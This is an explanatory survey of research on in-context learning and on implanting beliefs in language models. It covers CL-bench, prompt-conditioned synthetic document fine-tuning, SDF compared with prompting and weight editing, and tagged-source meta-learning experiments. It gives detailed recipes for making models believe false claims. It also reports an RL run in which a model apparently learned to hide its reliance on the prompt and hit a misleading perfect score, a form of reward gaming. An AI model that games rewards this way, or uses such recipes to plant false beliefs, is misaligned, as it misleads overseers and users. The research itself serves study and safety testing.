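A real correction often comes inside a manual, a contract or a set of rules, and the model has to apply it without a reminder. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test this kind of learning. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, such as the legal system of a fictional country and documentation for made-up software. Experts wrote the contexts with material that models could not know from training because it was obscure, invented or altered from real facts. Without the context, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks, so success depends on using the text.

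Even with the context, ten leading models of late 2025 solved only 17.2% of CL-bench tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The strict scoring explains much of the gap between these results and the near-perfect prompting results on invented celebrities. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer counts only if it meets every one. If a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements, it would solve 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%, of tasks. Real requirements are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a model can score low on CL-bench and still read most of the text correctly.

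A model can reject an error in the prompt and still fail to correct it fully. In one task, the user wants a drone to deliver hazardous material in gusting wind and asks the model to bypass the safety checks with a function called "force_launch_override", which does not exist in the supplied documentation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro identified the function as missing and refused to use it. But the alternative it offered met only two of the four requirements. It left out a function for requesting airspace that the documentation lists as mandatory, and it didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination.

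Across the ten models, 55% to 66% of failed answers ignored something in the context, and 60% to 66% misapplied something (many did both). Better models ignored the context less often but misapplied it about as often as the others. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only a little, from 21.2% to 23.7%, and all the models did worse as the input grew longer.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve existing methods on CL-bench and found limited gains over putting the full context in the prompt. It also traced 95.5% of the specification items it examined to the task or the context, most of them to explicit declarations. The information is usually stated plainly, but models fail to act on it. Models newer than those of late 2025 may well score higher.

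### Training a model to stop doubting its prompt

Models also differ in how readily they believe what is in their prompts, and developers can change this. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any fact a researcher put in its prompt, because ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) needs a new training run for each set of facts. Researchers implant beliefs to test how a model behaves in situations they can't stage, such as when it believes nobody is testing it.

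For their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, they had Claude models invent about 10,000 false facts and write hundreds of documents about each, all treating the fact as true. Each of these training examples began with one fact inside a "facts" tag in the system prompt, followed by a document about it. For instance, one tag said that a space mission had found Jupiter's Great Red Spot gone, and the document was a nostalgic farewell to the storm. The loss covered only the document, so Qwen3-8B learned to write like someone who takes for granted whatever is in the tag. The researchers also mixed in documents about true facts, so that the model would not learn to associate the tag with falsehood, and ordinary questions with an empty tag or no tag.

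They then filled the tag with claims that the model had never trained on. When the tag contained "Apple Inc. was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates" and a user asked how old the company was, the trained model reasoned that it *remembered* this founding date and, assuming the year was 2023, calculated an age of 28.

After training on 100 facts, the belief rate on simple questions rose from the original model's 0.09 to 0.65. It reached 0.86 after 10,000 facts, a gain of about 0.1 for each further tenfold increase. This rate is meant to exclude answers that name the prompt as their source, but the 0.65 probably includes some of them, since an appendix reports that the share of answers that never cite the prompt was about 0.54 after 100 facts. The first increase may therefore be smaller than it looks.

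Besides stopping the model from mentioning the tag, the training made it more likely to go along with false facts. In a smaller run with 40 training facts, the share of answers that went along with an unseen false fact, with or without citing it, rose from 0.30 to 0.57. The fully trained model also held on to a false fact through both of the user's objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

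Behaviour alone can't show whether the model had stopped treating the fact as doubtful or had only learned to respond as if it were true, so the researchers also examined its internal vectors with a Jacobian lens. The lens uses a matrix to convert a middle-layer vector into the form used at the last layer, where one can read off the tokens it points to. They counted how many of the top ten tokens were words like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model has read the fact.

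| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF on one false fact | That same fact | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

The original model registers a false statement as false while it reads. After prompt-conditioned SDF, this signal almost vanishes, even for facts that are new to the model. Both models read the same fact in the same tag, and only their weights differ. So the signal depends on what the model has learned in training about text in that position, and doesn't arise automatically when the model reads a statement in the prompt. Further training can largely remove it, here with about half a million examples covering some 1,000 facts. The experiment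 doesn't show which part of Qwen's earlier training produced the signal.

The effect also extended to untagged text. On a separate set of false statements in the system prompt, without a tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Training a model to accept what one part of its prompt says may make it less likely to question the rest.

This effect has limits. The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and on false claims from two public datasets the belief rate was lower, at about 0.6 after training on 4,000 facts. Events dated after the model's training data were harder to implant as its own knowledge, because the model tended to attribute them to the prompt. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, went along with the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but it went along without citing the prompt in at most 20% of its answers.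 It usually attributed the fact to the prompt, which is what a user would want for most other purposes.

Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never naming the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. This raised the belief rate further, but the reward targets nearly the same behavior that the belief rate measures. They warn that the model may simply have learned not to mention the tag, without believing the fact any more than before. In one early run, the belief rate reached a perfect but misleading 1.0 after the model had stopped writing almost any reasoning. The Jacobian lens readings are somewhat better evidence because the reward did not act on them directly. When the user objected, the final model more often gave up the facts that still produced more falsity words.

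## What does a model believe after being trained on false claims?

If a developer trains a model on enough documents that treat a false claim as true, the model will usually act on the claim and defend it against objections. The main exceptions are claims that contradict basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues showed this for synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which they compared with putting the same claims in the prompt and with editing the weights directly.

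If SDF can implant a false date, it can presumably implant a correction too. But the model may also absorb false text that nobody meant it to believe, and arguing with it afterwards may not help much.

### The recipe

Slocum and colleagues start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a false claim is true. They call this a universe context. One such claim is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the two before it). The supporting details in the description are all fictional. They include the discovery of this pattern by a Dr Elena Marconi in 2018, an analysis of 14 million trades, a brain-imaging study at Stanford and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23%.

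The extra detail makes the claim more believable and settles questions that a bare claim leaves open. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, for example, would a year still last as long? The rest of the recipe has four steps:

1. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then thinks of specific documents of each type, writes them, and criticises and revises each one. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, at a cost of about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku.
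2. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document and leave the tag out of the loss.
3. They mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They train a low-rank adapter of rank 64 on Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, which already has instruction training. The loss covers the documents as in pretraining, and each model learns one claim.

The tag and the web pages are there because a model trained only on the documents tends to bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. For example, a model trained on a claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, could mention the drug when a user asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding the tag and the web pages made such irrelevant mentions much less common but did not eliminate them.

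Developers have since used synthetic documents to teach models more than facts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used them to influence which values a model picks up from later training.

### The claims and the rival methods

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 claims in four classes, which differ in how strongly the model's existing knowledge contradicts them.

| Class | Claims | Example | Conflict with what the model knows |
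|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its cracks using methane from the air | Sounds plausible but is technically wrong |
| Events before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Contradicts some news coverage |
| Events after the training data ends | 5 | Assad's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | None |

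The last class shows little about false belief because the real events were surprising, so the model often found the false version more plausible before any training. A few of the listed claims also match real events, such as the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025.

For the prompting method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts for each claim, making them as convincing as it could. The researchers kept the prompt that worked best when the model had to choose between the true and false accounts, shown side by side.

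The third method, AlphaEdit, is a form of mechanistic editing, which changes selected weights by calculation instead of by training on text. It works on a matrix W in one layer, outside the attention operation, and treats it as a store that returns a value when given a key. To change the best temperature for baking a cake from 350 °F to 450 °F, it takes the model's vector at the end of the subject ("the optimal temperature for cake baking") as the key k. The value v is a vector that leads to the new answer. AlphaEdit then looks for a change Δ to the matrix that satisfies two conditions:

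(W + Δ)k = v and ΔK₀ = 0

The first makes the key return the new value. In the second, K₀ holds vectors that the researchers collected from 20,000 Wikipedia passages. Since Δ has no effect on these vectors, the edit should leave the model's other knowledge alone.

This suits a single association between two short phrases, but a universe context contains many connected facts. The researchers split each context into single sentences and struggled to get their length right. "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Identifying it makes the sentence longer, and the vector at the end of the subject then also reflects the added words before it, which makes the key less precise. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each fact did not help. The comparison therefore puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, and the method may do better on the simple facts it was built for.

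### Does the model use the claim?

The judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, could also label an answer ambiguous. The researchers dropped these answers, so the belief rate here is the share of the remaining answers that fit the false account.

The first of the three tests, generality, is whether the model applies the claim when nobody mentions it. In one task for the Fibonacci claim, a user wants help with a trading program that predicts badly around certain price levels. The SDF model recommended modelling "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring", the invented theory, and cited Dr Marconi's research. The AlphaEdit model also suggested calculating Fibonacci price levels, but it never mentioned the theory. Some real traders calculate these levels, so its answer gives no sign that it had learned the claim.

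In a second question, a university committee had to choose between teaching its finance students more psychology and teaching them more quantitative methods. The SDF model recommended psychology and neuroscience, citing the fictional brain-imaging study. The AlphaEdit model listed arguments for both and suggested a mixture.

For the third question, the models gave rough estimates of the tuition revenue from graduate programmes that combine the two fields in the northeastern United States. The SDF model assumed 14 programmes of 68 students, with each student paying $64,350 a year, and reached $66 million after some adjustments. The prompted model estimated $23 million and the AlphaEdit model $23.4 million. Each model answered only once, so the difference could be chance. The SDF model also attributed the demand for such programmes to the invented research, which is more telling than the difference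 in estimates. The prompted model did the same more briefly.

Across the 24 claims, prompting and SDF both led models to use the false claim in most tasks of this kind, though less often for egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this. The SDF result is more surprising because a request to repair a trading program looks nothing like the training documents. SDF models also gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean after training only on English text.

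Differences in training data probably explain why this seems to conflict with the experiments in which fine-tuned models could hardly use a new fact outside its trained wording. Those models saw each fact in a few dozen sentences at most, often in one fixed order. SDF supplies tens of thousands of documents that present the claim in many contexts and state many of its consequences, so the model has less to infer.

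### Does the claim survive a challenge?

Prompting and SDF give different results on the second test, robustness. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. The false claim is that they approved it by 52% to 48%.

Before asking about the vote, the researchers warned each model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF model still replied that the amendment had passed, "according to verified information". The prompted model replied that voters had defeated the amendment. The AlphaEdit model also gave the true result, probably because the edit had failed to implant the false claim.

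Next, they showed each model an answer containing the false result and said that another model with some false beliefs had written it. The prompted model found the error and added that 59% had voted against the amendment. The SDF model looked for a mistake in the wrong place, became confused about whether the courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, and again concluded that the amendment had passed.

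In a debate with a second model, the SDF model defended the story by citing high turnout in rural counties, a detail from its universe context. The prompted model apologised in its last answer and called its own account "problematic", but it never gave the true result. The SDF model's holding out is not strong evidence of stubbornness, because the opponent's arguments were rather weak. The opponent mainly insisted that such a narrow win could not have had such immediate legal effects, which isn't a very good reason to doubt a vote count.

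SDF models mostly kept their false beliefs under these challenges, while prompted models often lost theirs. Egregious claims were the exception. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Putting an egregious claim in the system prompt of a model already trained on it also reduced belief. Perhaps the model is more likely to check a claim that is written out.

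Slocum and colleagues tested whether SDF models were just pretending to believe the false claims by setting up situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. A model that had only been told to pretend often dropped the false claim in these situations. SDF models kept it more often, at least when the claim was subtle or was about an event before the training data ended.

Longer reasoning also barely changed the belief rate. The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case its reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350 °F, but it still chose 450 °F. Models switched between the false claim and the true one partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Larger models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families believed the implanted claims at least as strongly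 as smaller ones, so there is little reason to expect that scale alone will solve the problem.

Detailed evidence in the prompt was much more effective than argument. When a web search appeared to return the full true account, SDF models often abandoned the false claim. But for most types of claim, the original model was about as easily swayed when the search returned the *false* account. An authoritative-looking text in the prompt could therefore override what a model had learned in training, whether or not the text was true. The same accounts had less influence when a user supplied them, and least when they were in the system prompt.

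### What do the activations show?

The third test applies a probe, which is a simple classifier, to the model's internal vectors. The probe learned to tell true statements from false ones using 200 statements about the categories of real companies, artists, plants and so on. Slocum and colleagues then used it on multiple-choice questions about the implanted claims. They counted a belief as implanted only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

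By this measure, both prompting and SDF worked for most claims, though again not for the most egregious. This is a little odd given Sutradhar and Roger's finding that Qwen3-8B represented false statements in its prompt as false. However, Slocum and colleagues used a different model, and their probe read the vectors after an answer to a question rather than right after the claim. Their prompts were also the most convincing of twenty. When they added the warning about false fine-tuning, the probe's readings fell more for prompted claims than for trained ones.

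They then made the test harder by looking for *any* linear difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and added 20 topics that they had not trained it on. They trained a new probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. Because they had implanted the true claims in the same way as the false ones, the probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic training data.

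This linear probe identified most of the false claims, even those implanted by SDF. It missed all five claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, failing to distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

A probe's ability to detect a false claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The probe partly relied on features linked to false statements and hypothetical scenarios, which do suggest doubt. But it also relied on features for how normal or expected something is, and the synthetic documents use words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages. Some of what the probe detected may therefore reflect how the documents describe the claims rather than disbelief.

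### What makes a claim stick?

Training on more documents increases belief in a false claim, up to a point. With 500 documents, models hardly adopted the claims. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and belief in egregious claims kept rising with more. For the more plausible claims, repeating far fewer documents also worked, as long as the total amount of training stayed the same. Repetition worked less well for an egregious claim about programmers' habits, where belief fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000 repeated ones.

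Models apply a claim more widely when the documents they are trained on are more varied. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents each time but changed how many different instructions they used. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks that used the claim indirectly. A developer who checks a correction only by asking about it directly could therefore miss that the model isn't using it elsewhere.

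In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) also found that varied text teaches more than a compact summary, but their experiment shows that a recall test can easily mislead. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write 7,500 questions, along with 15 documents about each event in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blogs. After they removed duplicates and questions that GPT-4o could answer without the documents, 3,036 questions remained.

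They then trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on documents about two-thirds of the events, mixed with a much larger amount of web text. Its accuracy on four-option questions about these events rose from 31.9% to 45.3%. Accuracy rose almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%, on questions about the other third, which the documents didn't cover. Most of the improvement therefore can't come from remembering the events in the documents.

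One question about an unseen event was who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon". The options were "Thomas Bright", "tie", "Western and Eastern" and "acoustic engineering and psychological principles". A model that has learned to expect a person's name can answer this without any information about the event. "Western and Eastern" was a wrong option in nearly a third of all the questions, and learning to avoid it accounts for some of the gain.

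The model learned least from structured fact sheets, which list the people, places and dates of each event, even though it memorised them almost perfectly. The format may not be the only cause, because there was only one sheet per event and the model saw each sheet many more times than texts in other formats. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that documents worked better than plain explanatory text.

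FictionalQA measures recall and provides very little evidence about belief. The invented events don't replace anything the model already knew, nobody challenges its answers, and the questions are worded as if the events happened. A model could pick the right name while treating the story as fiction. The problem with unseen events is also less serious for the SDF results, because a model can't guess Dr Marconi's name from the style of the documents.

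Documents also produce stronger belief when they agree with each other and state the claim plainly. Slocum and colleagues started with documents that were vague, contradicted the universe context in places, and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent or more direct increased belief substantially, while making them more realistic had much less effect. Training data that contains both an error and its correction is also inconsistent, so it may well produce a weaker belief than either version would alone, but this experiment doesn't show which version the model would be more likely to believe.

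The probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before training was also a good predictor of success. It accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well.

The same probably applies to true statements. A correction will seem implausible to a model that is confident of the error, so a developer may need more documents, and more varied ones, to train the model to accept it.

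### Does it matter who makes the claim?

Earlier research had suggested that language models might learn during training to judge a claim by its source, much as people often do. Slocum and colleagues tested this by rewriting their finished documents in three versions. The first named only real, well-known people and institutions, the second used believable invented ones, and the third had no names or other signs of authority. All three produced about the same level of belief.

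Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests. But it often also made the documents more generic, so it is hard to tell which change caused the drop.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than "models ignore sources", because no version used a source with a record of being wrong, such as a known hoax site. Each version also used only one kind of source, so the model could not learn that one kind was more reliable than another.

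Low credibility is also different from negation. An anonymous article may be accurate, but a text that labels a claim false gives the reader a direct reason to reject it. Slocum and colleagues tested such labels in a separate experiment. They began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false.

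Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Training on a warning did not make the models reject the claim, even though, when the researchers asked them directly, the models easily recognised from the warning that such documents were untrustworthy.

This is closer to a correction, but still quite different. The warning was followed by a document of about 500 tokens that argued for the claim, and training made all of that text more probable, whereas a good correction spends most of its words on the true version. Still, the result suggests that a single disclaimer at the top of a false document does little to keep a model trained on it from believing the claim.

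One kind of label did prevent the false belief. The researchers trained models on conversations in which the system prompt gave the false account, called it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed this prompt, the models no longer gave the false answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents instead of conversations reduced belief but did not reliably prevent it.

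## Can a model learn to discount unreliable text while it trains?

It can in small experiments. When a label on training text regularly accompanies false statements, a model can learn to take less from later text with the same label, even if nothing in the later training rewards this. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues first reported this effect in 2023 and described it in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). To their knowledge, they were the first to demonstrate unambiguously that ordinary training can produce it.

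Meta-learning means learning how to learn. Researchers usually design an algorithm for it, such as one that searches for starting weights that let a model learn a new task well in a few updates. Here the meta-learning is implicit, because the researchers only trained the model to predict text.

A retraction notice is also a label on a claim. If a model can learn to trust text with a certain label less, then training it on a falsehood with that label won't necessarily make it treat the falsehood as true.

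### One alias at a time

Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the names of 4,000 famous people, half of them women, with random strings called aliases. They then fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages.

Suppose the alias xyz stands for Cleopatra. One training text in the first stage defines the alias, and might read "mfqzok xyz Cleopatra", where "mfqzok" is a tag, a random string with no meaning. Other texts are questions with answers, such as "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen". Each text is separate, so the model can't use attention to look up the definition when it predicts the answer. But if it has stored in its weights that xyz is Cleopatra, it can predict "Queen" more easily, because it learned in pretraining that Cleopatra was a queen.

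A different tag always goes with wrong definitions. For example, the definition "wbyjet abc Socrates" might appear alongside questions about abc whose answers fit someone else who lived in the United Kingdom. Storing this definition makes the model's predictions about abc worse.

In the second stage, the model trains only on definitions of new aliases, such as "mfqzok bgn Darwin" and "wbyjet qwe Curie", with no questions. The researchers then ask the model what bgn and qwe did. They score the answers as if both definitions were true, so the right answer for qwe is the one that fits Curie. A model that has learned to distrust the tag wbyjet should do worse on qwe than on bgn.

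| Stage | Tag on the definition | People | Questions in training | Definition fits the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reliable | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| First | Unreliable | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| First | No definition | 400 | Yes | – |
| Second | Reliable | 320 | No | Yes, in the test |
| Second | Unreliable | 320 | No | Yes, in the test |
| Second | Never seen before | 320 | No | Yes, in the test |

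The score is exact match, the share of questions where the model's answer is identical to an accepted one. The researchers repeated the procedure 20 times, each time with new aliases and tags and a new division of the people into groups.

After the first stage, the model did best on people with reliable definitions. It did slightly worse on people with unreliable definitions than on those with no definition. The false definitions therefore did some harm, even though the training data contradicted all of them.

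After the second stage, the model answered questions about aliases in bgn's group better than questions about those in qwe's group. The gap was small but consistent across the 20 runs. It was wider when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, though scores on that test were lower overall.

The training loss on the definitions was almost the same for both tags. The model had apparently learned the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, but used one kind more than the other to answer questions. A developer who watched only the training loss would have missed this difference.

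### What strengthens the effect, and a result that doesn't fit

A model learns to discount text by its tag only if the tag helps predict whether the text is correct. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often the reliable tag went with correct definitions and the unreliable tag with wrong ones. At 50%, the tag carried no information and made no difference to what the model learned. As the percentage rose, the model relied increasingly on definitions with the reliable tag over those with the unreliable tag. At 95%, it relied more on *wrong* definitions with the reliable tag than on correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though the questions in its training data showed which definitions were correct. If the same happens with real sources, a model could absorb a trusted source's rare mistakes despite evidence against them.

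The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable in Pythia with 1 billion weights. It also appeared in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and in the larger GPT-Neo models. The evidence for T5, which has a different design, is mixed. The paper counts T5 as a replication, but its appendix reports that T5 showed no effect after two-stage training on a second dataset, about films and books.

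Word order matters too. The standard definition gives the tag, then the alias, then the person. The researchers tried all six orders and found a clear effect only when the person came last. The reversal curse would predict this, since the test questions mention the alias and need the person, and a label can't change how a model uses a fact it can't retrieve.

One result doesn't fit, and the researchers could not explain it. In the second stage, they also used a tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on aliases whose definitions had this new tag than on those whose definitions had the reliable one. The order reversed when the researchers trained on the data from both stages at once.

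Perhaps the first stage taught the model to discount the unreliable tag but not to give the reliable tag extra trust. That would not explain why the new tag did better than the reliable one rather than equally well. Interference is one possibility, since the reliable tag had already appeared before a thousand other names, but the experiment did not test this.

### Why would a label change what the model learns?

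Gradient alignment is the explanation with the most support. A gradient update on a definition also changes the loss on every other text. For a small step, the change in the loss on a question is approximately

change in question loss ≈ −η · (g_definition · g_question)

where η is again the step size, each g is the gradient for that text, and the dot is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and training on "mfqzok bgn Darwin" also makes the right answers about bgn more likely. If they are at right angles, the model learns the definition's wording and nothing about the questions.

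After the first stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the gradients of definitions and questions on aliases that the model had not yet trained on. The two gradients pointed in more similar directions for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. The squared distance between them did not differ between the tags, or was perhaps larger for the reliable tag, probably because that tag also produced larger gradients.

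By the formula above, however, better alignment is almost the same thing as the effect it is meant to explain, so we still need to explain why the first stage produces it. The researchers suggest an explanation based on earlier theoretical work, which found that training in small batches favours weights at which different batches have similar gradients. Training might align only correct definitions with their questions, because this helps the model predict the answers, whereas aligning wrong definitions makes its predictions worse.

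If so, larger batches should weaken the effect, and they did. It almost disappeared when each update used nearly the whole dataset. But the model's scores also fell on everything else, so larger batches may have weakened the effect simply by making the model learn less.

The second proposal, selective retrieval, concerns what happens when the model answers. The model might store definitions slightly differently depending on their tag, learn in the first stage to use only those with the reliable tag, and then do the same with new definitions. If so, its activations during a question about xyz should contain some information about the tag that came with xyz.

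The researchers trained a linear probe to find this trace. With the standard word order, the probe could not detect which tag an alias had, or even whether it had a definition. When the alias came before the tag, the probe succeeded. Since implicit meta-learning occurs with both orders, it probably doesn't depend on the model recalling the tag. In a July 2024 summary of the paper, Krasheninnikov calls selective retrieval "wrong / incomplete as stated". But a failed linear probe doesn't prove that selective retrieval is wrong, and the paper leaves open a version in which the model retrieves only reliable definitions, and noise in place of the others.

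The tag changes the effect of an update on later questions that don't contain the tag, and two reasonable accounts of what the model learned don't explain why. The model may have learned what the tags mean, with "mfqzok" standing for "is" and "wbyjet" for "is not". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a related account, in which the model infers from its training data how reliable each source is. But knowing what a tag means would help the model only when the tag is present.

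The researchers also tested real negation, but they describe the experiment only in a footnote. They skipped the first stage and trained the model on definitions that used "is" and "is not" as the tags. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model gave the name in the definition more often if the definition used "is". On questions about the person's attributes, such as the country where they lived, it did no better with "is" than with "is not". So a model trained on "qwe is not Curie" may become less likely to name Curie while still answering other questions as though qwe were Curie. This is weak evidence, because the footnote gives no scores and low scores overall could have hidden a difference.

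### Do other experiments find the same thing?

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in GPT-3, a much larger model with 175 billion weights. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. They then tested which outlet's description the model would give for the remaining 20.

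| Share of unsourced descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Share of test answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

These shares are much clearer evidence than the small gap in Pythia, but the task was easier because the model only had to repeat a description. When the researchers asked it to *act* as the more reliable outlet described, early results were inconclusive.

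Conflicting claims are the closest match to a correction, and *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested them directly. The researchers invented 1,000 people and wrote two incompatible biographies for each, with different birth dates, universities and employers. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both versions, then checked which version the model gave a higher probability. A score of 50% would mean no preference.

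To create a reliable source, they began biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers formed two groups that gave conflicting versions of each person's biography. For some people, extra biographies with no source supported one group's version over the other's, by up to nine to one. For the rest, the model saw only the two conflicting versions. It had almost no preference between these when both groups had received equal support for the first set of people. As that support became more lopsided, the model increasingly preferred the group whose version had usually had more support.

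The preference also developed when every biography cited the same "Global News" and the only clue to reliability was whether the volume number was above or below 1,000, so it did not depend on memorising particular names.

The position of the source in the text seems to matter. The model's internal vectors for biographies from the same group moved closer together when the source came first, but not when it came last. A source at the end can't influence the model's predictions of the facts before it. A label calling a claim false may therefore work better before the claim, although Li and colleagues did not report how position affected the model's preference between the two versions.

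Llama 2 also had preferences before any of this training. It favoured facts from biographies in newspaper style over those in the style of a novel 63.9% of the time, and correctly spelled text over misspelled text 59.5% of the time. The preference for newspapers held even when the test statements were in the style of a novel. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learned in pretraining which styles tend to agree with the rest of its data. As evidence, they reversed the preference by making novels agree with the majority.

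But a claim that most texts agree with can still be false. Many texts repeat common misconceptions, and a correction usually appears in only a few texts at first. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model into trusting the wrong sources.

Li and colleagues trained on everything at once, so only the two-stage design shows that a label changes how a model learns from *later* text. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) instead used the aliases to test whether a model retains information about when it learned something. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on six sets of aliases, one after another. Linear probes could distinguish aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared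 with 50% for guessing.

A model could in principle use a trace of when it learned something to prefer a correction over an older error. In *Fresh in memory*, a model trained to report this trace named the right training stage for unseen aliases about 80% of the time. This result doesn't show whether models use the trace to settle contradictions without such training.

### Why did sources matter so little for synthetic documents?

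These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, who found that a model's belief in a false claim changed little whether the text named prestigious sources, invented sources or no sources. This is most likely because Slocum and colleagues' training data contained no evidence about which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model saw a thousand definitions with each tag, along with thousands of questions that confirmed or contradicted them. When the tag was right only half the time, the tag made no difference to their model either.

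That can't be the full explanation, because a model should already know something about real institutions from pretraining. But the preferences Li and colleagues found for newspapers and good spelling were modest, and they appeared in a comparison of two versions that were each in only five biographies. The 40,000 documents that agree on each of Slocum and colleagues' claims could easily outweigh a mild preference about sources.

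Artificial tags probably explain less. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that their method also works with definitions such as "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra", and Li and colleagues used newspaper names. Still, a fixed string at the start of a text is easier to notice than a professor's name in the third paragraph.

Slocum and colleagues also used a different model, with 70 billion weights. Implicit meta-learning gets stronger with size in the Pythia models, so size alone should have made sources matter more. Their model had also been instruction-tuned, and they trained it with a low-rank adapter. Either of these might weaken the effect, but no experiment described here isolates them from the other differences.

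If the missing evidence is the main reason, a developer could supply it by choosing a fixed marker for retracted claims and putting it in front of many claims that the rest of the training data contradicts. The developer could then put the same marker in front of newly retracted claims. The experiments suggest that the model would learn less from the marked claims, but not that it would reject them, since even false definitions with the unreliable tag did some harm.

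### Source labels in pretraining

Pretraining would be the natural time to teach a model about sources, because pretraining data contains the most evidence about which sources agree. But developers usually remove the information about where a text came from. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models judge sources in their prompts, argues that models therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. That fits the preference for newspaper prose that Li and colleagues found.

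Marking useful text can help a model learn. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on data in which seven-eighths of the tokens were junk, and the models stored much less of the useful information in the rest. Adding a special token to the start of every useful text reversed much of this loss. With the token, models that saw each useful fact 300 times stored about as much as models trained without junk did after 100 times. Nothing in the training data explained that the token meant "useful". However, the junk here was useless because its facts rarely came up again, whereas the unreliable definitions in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment were false.

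Real web addresses have a similar benefit. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's address in front of it for most of pretraining and left it out at the end, so that the model could also work without it. This improved models with 600 million to 8 billion weights. Scrambled addresses helped too, which suggests that an address helps mainly by marking which documents belong together. The random tags in the alias experiments worked the same way, since they had no meaning until the model was trained on the text they appeared with.

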